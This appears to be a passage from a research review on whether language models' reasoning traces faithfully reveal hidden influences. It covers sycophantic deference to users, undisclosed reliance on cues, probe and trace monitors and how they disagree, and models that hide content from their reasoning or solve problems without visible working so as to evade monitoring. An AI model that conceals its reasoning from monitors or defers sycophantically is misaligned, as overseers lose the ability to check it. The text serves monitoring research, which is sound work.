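In a trace that agrees with the user, a sentence is a *sycophantic anchor* if it lowers the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. A study of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B found at least one strong anchor in 87% of the 101 traces that agreed with the user and in 13% of the 408 that did not. Sycophantic anchors were most common between 5% and 15% of the way through the trace.

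The two settings differ, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with a cue that acts through many small nudges. Macar and colleagues removed the cue and chose traces that never mentioned it. Duszenko left the user's suggestion in the prompt, and many of the traces refer to it. In one example, the user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, and the model cites this in the sentence where it turns to the wrong answer. The word "user" was ten times as common in sycophantic anchors as in sentences that committed the model to the correct answer. A model can openly decide to defer to the user in one sentence, but there is no such sentence to find when the influence never appears in the text.

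The number of anchors also makes them hard to interpret as moments of commitment. Duszenko reports 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 101 traces, an average of more than 14 per trace. The importances along a trace should add up to the total fall in accuracy, which cannot exceed 100 points. Fourteen falls of at least 50 points add up to 700 or more, so accuracy would also have to rise by at least 600 points. Yet Duszenko found only 360 sentences with rises of 50 points or more in all 509 traces. Either accuracy repeatedly fell sharply and recovered in smaller steps, or the count does not follow the stated formula. The anchors do not show in either case that each trace turns at a single point.

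Duszenko concludes that sycophancy "builds gradually" because probes distinguished types of anchor with 55% to 68% accuracy at the end of the prompt and 73% to 78% at the anchor itself. But the gradual increase covers only the 30 tokens before an anchor, or one to two sentences, so the change could still be abrupt on the scale of a whole trace. Duszenko also rules out influence from the prompt, although accuracy at the end of the prompt is high enough in some models to leave that possible. Resampling the same traces with and without the user's suggestion would provide better evidence.

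### Cost and precision

Resampling a 50-sentence trace 100 times from each sentence takes 5,000 continuations. Each continuation rewrites half the trace on average, so the total is equivalent to about 2,500 complete traces. Doing this for 40 traces takes 200,000 continuations. The maths traces in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so resampling one such trace 100 times from each sentence would generate roughly 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to offline analysis than to monitoring a model in use. Wei and colleagues give the computation it requires as one reason for scoring sentences from the probabilities of existing text instead.

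A sample of 100 continuations per sentence is too small to measure a small nudge. The difference between the estimates at two neighbouring sentences has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, or up to 16 with Duszenko's 20 continuations. A curve that rises by 69 percentage points over 30 sentences rises by an average of only 2.3 per sentence. For a difference that small to be twice its standard error, each estimate could need nearly 4,000 continuations. The experiment can therefore show a broad upward trend in one trace, but it can't identify which sentences nudged the model.

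A hundred continuations give a better estimate of the cue's average effect when each comes from a different trace than when they all come from one. To save samples, an investigator can also start by cutting each trace at five or ten points, then add more cuts where the curve changes most.

### Models that hide their reasoning or need less of it

The method requires the model's actual reasoning text and a way to make the model continue from part of it. Open-weight models allow both. The summaries that many closed models show can't be used instead, because the model did not write them as part of its reasoning. Evaluators sometimes get special access. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, used a separate version of GPT-5 with visible reasoning. Even with visible reasoning, an evaluator can resample only if they can also edit the trace and have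 the model continue from it.

Newer models may also put less of their reasoning into words. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

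OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better base models (the starting point for later training) to the ability to reason without a trace. OpenAI expects monitoring through traces to become harder as models improve.

A model that can work out an answer without writing out its reasoning also has more opportunity to respond to a cue that way. This would still show in the averaged curve, because the gap between the cued and uncued prompts would stay wide to the last sentence. The investigator would know that the cue bypassed the text, but would need the model's activations to find out where it acted.

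## Comparing the methods with behaviour and with one another

An investigator who finds signs of a cue with one method would like to confirm them with a second. The two sets of results might agree on the overall rate of cue influence, on which traces the cue influenced, or on where in a trace the influence appears.

Equal rates are weak evidence that two methods agree, because the methods can flag different traces equally often. When Hong and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a probe detected reliance on the cue in 13.8% of answers, and a judge model found that 12.7% of traces acknowledged the cue. Only 3.7% of answers met both criteria. Similarly, in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do better on one test of their traces. Scores on other tests often rose too, but the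 gains came mostly from different traces.

Three of the tests in the table below change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. The filler-token test replaces the trace with dots, the unlearning test removes a step's content from the model's parameters, and the step-removal score deletes steps from the text.

| Methods | What researchers compared | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and behavioural label | Verdicts | 93–96% agreement, but such labels trained the probe | Hong and colleagues |
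| Probe and disclosure | Verdicts | 68–81% agreement, where chance would give 58–77% | Hong and colleagues |
| Disclosure and filler-token test | Verdicts on undisclosed traces | 0–56% pass (professor cue) | Zaman and Srivastava |
| Disclosure and unlearning test | Verdicts on undisclosed traces | 0–94% pass (professor cue) | Zaman and Srivastava |
| Filler-token test and mediation analysis | Ranking of cues | Mostly the same | Zaman and Srivastava |
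| Filler-token and unlearning tests | Averages and individual traces | Averages rise together, individual traces rarely do (no planted cue) | Sun and colleagues |
| Step-removal score and behavioural label | Verdicts | AUROC of 0.389 and 0.251, worse than guessing | Angdembay and colleagues |
| Probe and trace monitor | Scores for each trace | Correlation of 0.05 (no planted cue) | Angdembay and colleagues |
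| Probe and mediation analysis | Verdicts | Apparently nobody has compared them | – |
| Probe and transplants | Location | Apparently nobody has compared them | – |
| Activation patching and resampling | Location | Apparently nobody has compared them | – |

### The probe's verdict and the trace's account

Hong and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to MMLU questions, such as "I think the answer is (D) but I'm curious to hear what you think." They used a linear probe to classify whether the model had relied on the suggestion, and Qwen3-32B to classify whether the trace acknowledged it.

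| Model | Probe and trace | Probe only | Trace only | Neither | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8% | 27.0% | 4.6% | 57.6% | 68% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.7% | 10.1% | 9.0% | 77.2% | 81% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.0% | 29.9% | 2.0% | 59.1% | 68% | 59% |

The last column shows how often two unrelated verdicts would agree by chance if each were positive as often as these are. Qwen3's 81% agreement is only four points above chance, although it looks like the best result.

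For Llama, the probe detected reliance that the trace did not acknowledge in 27.0% of answers. The judge was lenient about what counted as an acknowledgement, so these traces should contain no sign that the model was aware of the suggestion. However, the judge also counted traces that mentioned the suggestion to reject it. In one example, the user suggests that lemons at five for $2.00 cost 10 cents each. Qwen3 correctly calculates 40 cents and tells the user the suggestion is wrong, which counts as an acknowledgement. Qwen3's 9.0% in the "trace only" column therefore includes correct rejections as well as any false claims of reliance.

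The choice of judge matters particularly for cues that appeal to sycophancy. When Young compared ways to classify disclosures, the rates differed most for these cues, by 43 percentage points.

Hong and colleagues summarise each row of the table as an alignment score. For the positive cases they calculate

F₁ = 2 × both / (2 × both + probe only + trace only),

then do the same for the negative cases, with "neither" in place of "both", and average the two. Llama gets 0.41 and 0.78, for a score of 0.595. This treats an undisclosed cue and an unnecessary mention as equally bad, which is a poor fit for monitoring. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length before answering, its score fell from 0.586 to 0.352, yet undisclosed reliance fell from 10.1% of answers to 0.5%. The score fell because the trace mentioned the suggestion in another 60% of answers where the probe detected no reliance.

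Most of this disclosure was in the reasoning, which users may not see. When the probe detected reliance, the full output acknowledged the suggestion in 91% to 93% of cases, but the final answer alone did so in only 24% to 41%.

### Agreement built into the labels

Hong and colleagues repeated the comparison using a behavioural label, whether the model switched to the cued option, instead of the probe. The alignment scores were 0.607 for Llama, 0.571 for Qwen3 and 0.581 for Gemma, close to the 0.595, 0.586 and 0.574 obtained with the probe. The probe and the behavioural label agreed on 92.7%, 95.9% and 93.7% of individual answers, respectively.

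The probe learned from behavioural labels, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. According to the paper's appendix, it shows only how well the probe reproduces its training label on new cases. If the labels count some ordinary mistakes as influence, and something in the activations predicts those mistakes, the probe will learn to count them as influence too. (The paper describes the training label both as a switch of answer and as a rise of more than 0.1 in the cued option's probability, but either label comes from comparing outputs with and without the cue.) The probes' held-out accuracy of 83% to 91% has the same limitation.

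How impressive the agreement is also depends on where the probe reads the activations, which the paper describes inconsistently. The main text gives the position as the last token of the suggestion, before the model has written anything, while the appendix gives it as the answer letter. The appendix is almost certainly right, since its table of settings also lists the answer letter and the analysis leaves out responses without one.

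The model has already chosen by the time it gives the answer letter, so a probe there may only need to detect that the choice matches the cue. Nguyen and colleagues' rule counts every answer that matches the cue as influenced, which is wrong only when the model would have chosen that option without the cue. Llama got 30.3% of the uncued questions wrong, so if its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would have chosen the cued one about 10% of the time. The rule would then agree with the behavioural label on at least 90% of answers. The same calculation gives at least 94% for Qwen3 and 92% for Gemma. The probes exceed these minimums by only two or three percentage points, and their figures come from the best of three runs.

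The agreement between the probe and the behavioural label supports the finding about disclosure. They differ on only about 7% of Llama's answers, so at least 20% of its answers must also count as undisclosed influence under the behavioural label. The finding therefore doesn't depend much on the probe, but this also means that the probe adds little to it.

An independent test would compare the probe's predictions with something that played no part in its training, such as the effect of patching the cue's path. The two might not agree. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke activations into features and identified those that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after a reasoning trace. They then measured how far the answer's probability fell when they removed these shared features. Cases with above-median overlap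 had an above-median fall 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These prompts contained no planted cue, but the result again suggests that finding information in activations reveals little about its effect.

### Training a model against the probe

Hong and colleagues also used the probe to train the models. They rewarded responses for being correct and for having a trace that matched the probe's output. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, worked best on the cued questions.

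| Model | Alignment score from the probe, before and after DPO | Alignment score from behaviour, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.595 → 0.689 | 0.607 → 0.674 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.586 → 0.707 | 0.571 → 0.652 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.574 → 0.729 | 0.581 → 0.694 |

The behavioural measure is more useful after training than before, because a model could learn to change the activations that the probe reads without changing whether it follows suggestions. Fresh behavioural labels would reveal this. In all three models, the behavioural gain was about 70% of the gain measured by the probe, so most of the improvement seems to be real. The models may have partly learned to change the probe's reading, but the difference could also be noise. A different training method, fine-tuning Llama only on responses where the probe and the trace agreed, produced a larger gain on the behavioural measure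 than on the probe.

However, a higher score may not be what an investigator wants. The largest change for Qwen3, seen in 8.2% of answers, was that the model stopped mentioning a suggestion that, according to the probe, it had not relied on. The judge counts rejecting a suggestion as mentioning it, so the training may have partly taught the model not to tell users that their suggestions were wrong.

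The paper's example of successful training on a cued question is also worrying. Before training, Llama ignored a wrong suggestion of D and correctly answered C. Afterwards, it acknowledged the suggestion and still argued for C, but answered D. The paper presents this as a change in how the model reports its reasoning, but the answer changed too. The accuracy figures come from questions without a suggestion, so they would not reveal this problem even if it were common.

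To test whether training had changed how much the models relied on the suggestion, Hong and colleagues removed it from cases where training had improved the match. Removing it changed the output 59.5% of the time before training and 62.7% afterwards, which suggests that the models mainly changed what they reported. But the probe helped select these cases, so it would be better to repeat the test on randomly chosen answers.

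Once a probe is part of the reward, its score is no longer good evidence that training worked. A probe can also become less accurate even when the model isn't trained against it. When Qwen3 switched to reasoning at length, the original probe's average F₁ fell from 0.920 to 0.775, and the researchers had to train a new one. After training a model against a probe, an investigator should therefore collect new behavioural labels and train a second probe that had no role in the reward.

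### Undisclosed traces that pass other tests

In the next two comparisons, disclosure seems to conflict with other measures of whether a trace is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applies two further tests to traces that did not disclose an influential cue.

The filler-token test keeps the cue in the prompt, replaces the trace with three dots and has the model answer again. A trace passes if the answer changes, because this means the model needed the trace to reach the cued option.

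The unlearning test targets one reasoning step at a time. Researchers train the model further to make it less likely to produce that step, while trying to leave its other behaviour unchanged. They then have the altered model answer without a trace. If unlearning any one step changes the answer, the whole trace passes. The test applies only when the original model gave the same answer with and without the trace.

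These are the results for two of the models with the professor cue:

| Model | Question set | Passed filler-token test | Passed unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | ARC-Easy | 531 of 1,181 (45%) | 239 of 711 (34%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | OpenbookQA | 34 of 233 (15%) | 25 of 191 (13%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | StrategyQA | 0 of 83 | 0 of 83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ARC-Easy | 61 of 158 (39%) | 54 of 83 (65%) |
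| Llama-3.2-3B | OpenbookQA | 16 of 54 (30%) | 32 of 34 (94%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | StrategyQA | 12 of 68 (18%) | 47 of 56 (84%) |

These results don't contradict the disclosure measure, because the tests measure different things. A trace can help produce the cued answer without mentioning the professor, as the mediation results also suggest.

The filler-token test also doesn't isolate the cue's effect, since the cue is present in both runs. A trace might be necessary only because the question is hard. A trace that fails the test may still have contributed to the answer, if the cue and the trace were each enough to produce it.

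The two tests can't confirm each other here because they mostly cover different traces. A trace passes the filler-token test if the answer changes when the trace is removed, which generally makes it ineligible for the unlearning test. On StrategyQA, for instance, 12 of Llama-3.2-3B's 68 traces passed the filler-token test and 56 failed, and the number eligible for the unlearning test was also 56.

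Side effects may also explain part of the high pass rates for unlearning. Zaman and Srivastava chose the training strength for Gemma so that at least 95% of predictions on unrelated questions stayed the same. If each round of unlearning had a 5% chance of accidentally changing an answer, an eight-step trace would have a 34% chance of passing for that reason alone (1 − 0.95⁸). Answers that have just switched because of a cue are probably less stable than most, so the true figure could be higher. A natural control would be to unlearn the same number of steps from unrelated traces.

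The filler-token test and mediation analysis are closer to measuring the same thing, and they broadly agree about which cues act through the text. On OpenbookQA, only 1 of Llama-3.3-70B's 471 traces passed the filler-token test with the metadata tag, so the tag alone was nearly always enough to produce the cued answer. For Qwen-3-32B, the pass rate was 25% with the tag and 72% with the black squares. Mediation analysis generally found larger direct effects for the tag and larger indirect effects for the squares. But both methods used the same switched answers, so answers that switched by chance could shift both results in the same direction.

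Sun and colleagues' training experiments involved no cues, but they help explain how the tests relate more generally. On OpenbookQA, training on the filler-token test raised the unlearning score by 0.040, which is 83% of the gain from training on unlearning directly. On LogiQA, it produced 79% of the gain. But of the 20 traces that improved most on the unlearning score, only two were also among the 20 that improved most on the filler-token score. If each list came from 500 questions, we would expect an overlap of about one trace by chance.

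How researchers measure the change in the answer seems to matter less than how they alter the trace. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), three ways of scoring the effect of the same intervention correlated at 0.67 or higher. Sun and colleagues found that scores from different interventions can conflict. Training models to be more sensitive to mistakes inserted in the trace worsened their scores on paraphrased traces in 8 of 12 cases.

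### When a rationalisation depends on its steps more than a solution does

Angdembay and colleagues report a more surprising result. They used a step-removal score, which for a trace of T steps is

score = (1/T) Σ |P(a | whole trace) − P(a | trace without step i)|,

where a is the model's answer and the sum covers all the steps. A high score means that deleting steps changes the probability of the answer a lot. Researchers normally take this as a sign that the trace is faithful.

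The undisclosed cue-induced flips usually had higher scores than the ordinary solutions, although they were expected to have lower ones. When the cue was the user's suggestion, using a low score to identify these flips gave an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen-2.5-7B. When the cue was the answer-key note, the values were 0.390 and 0.270.

Suppose a model can solve a problem easily and writes four correct steps. Its answer has a probability of 0.95, and deleting any one step lowers this to 0.90 because the model can fill the gap. The score, which is the average drop, is 0.05. Now suppose a model that would normally fail writes four steps leading to the suggested answer. The probability is 0.95, but deleting the steps one at a time lowers it to 0.35, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90. The score is 0.25, because the model can't easily reconstruct an argument it would not have found unaided.

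The design makes this pattern especially likely because only the flips come from problems the model had failed at first. Angdembay and colleagues recognise that the result confirms their explanation but is not fully independent evidence against the score.

Scores for human-labelled traces without planted cues fit the same explanation. Among correct answers, the average was 0.230 for faithful traces and 0.405 for rationalisations. Among wrong answers, where the model presumably couldn't reconstruct a correct solution, the averages were much closer, at 0.371 for faithful traces and 0.397 for unfaithful ones.

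The behavioural label is meant to show whether the cue changed the answer, while the step-removal score shows how much the answer depends on the written steps. A cue that works through a persuasive argument should score highly on both. The result is therefore consistent with the transplants, in which text written under a cue was enough to lead an uncued model to the cued answer. Dependence on the text is not evidence that nothing hidden influenced it.

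Angdembay and colleagues also cite *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026), which by their account reports below-chance AUROCs for related metrics on traces constructed so that the correct labels are known. If the traces also come from comparing problems a model can solve with ones it can't, the same explanation may apply. If not, the metrics may have a more general problem.

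### A correlation near zero

Angdembay and colleagues also compared a probe with a trace monitor, GPT-4o-mini, on 144 human-labelled traces from Llama-3.1-8B that had wrong answers and no planted cue. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.05, which might suggest that the probe and the monitor detect different things.

But both detectors were weak, with AUROCs of 0.656 for the probe and 0.599 for the monitor. If scores are bell-shaped and there are equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful traces, these AUROCs correspond to correlations of about 0.27 and 0.17 with the true label. If both detectors also measure the same property and make unrelated errors, the expected correlation between them is the product of those two correlations, or about 0.05.

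Two poor measures of one quantity would therefore produce the observed correlation. The detectors could also be picking up different kinds of unfaithfulness, particularly since a sample of 144 leaves an uncertainty of about ±0.16 in the correlation. In either case, they should be more useful together than separately. Averaging their standardised scores gave an AUROC of 0.699, an estimated improvement of between 0.02 and 0.19 over the monitor alone. Nobody appears to have reported the same correlation for cued traces.

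### Agreement about location

There is the least evidence about where in a trace a cue acts. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probe could recover the cue at the start and end of the trace but hardly at all in the middle, while Macar and colleagues' transplant curves mostly rose gradually throughout. These findings are compatible because a probe detects information about the cue, while a transplant measures how the text affects the answer. They also come from different models and questions.

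*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) comes closer to comparing locations, though without planted cues. Its probes predicted with at least 80% accuracy which reasoning steps could be removed, before the model had written the steps that followed. But the labels came from another method based on activations, so this agreement is also partly a result of the study's design.

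A direct comparison would use the same cued traces for both methods. Ten cuts in each of 40 traces, with 100 continuations from each cut, would require 40,000 continuations. At every cut, the investigator would record the probe's score and the share of cued answers when the model continues without the cue. If the share rose where the probe could not recover the cue, the cue would be influencing answers through the text in a way the probe misses. If the probe recovered the cue but the share did not rise, either the model was not using that information or the information had not yet affected the text. Repeating the continuations with the cue back in the prompt would help distinguish these cases.
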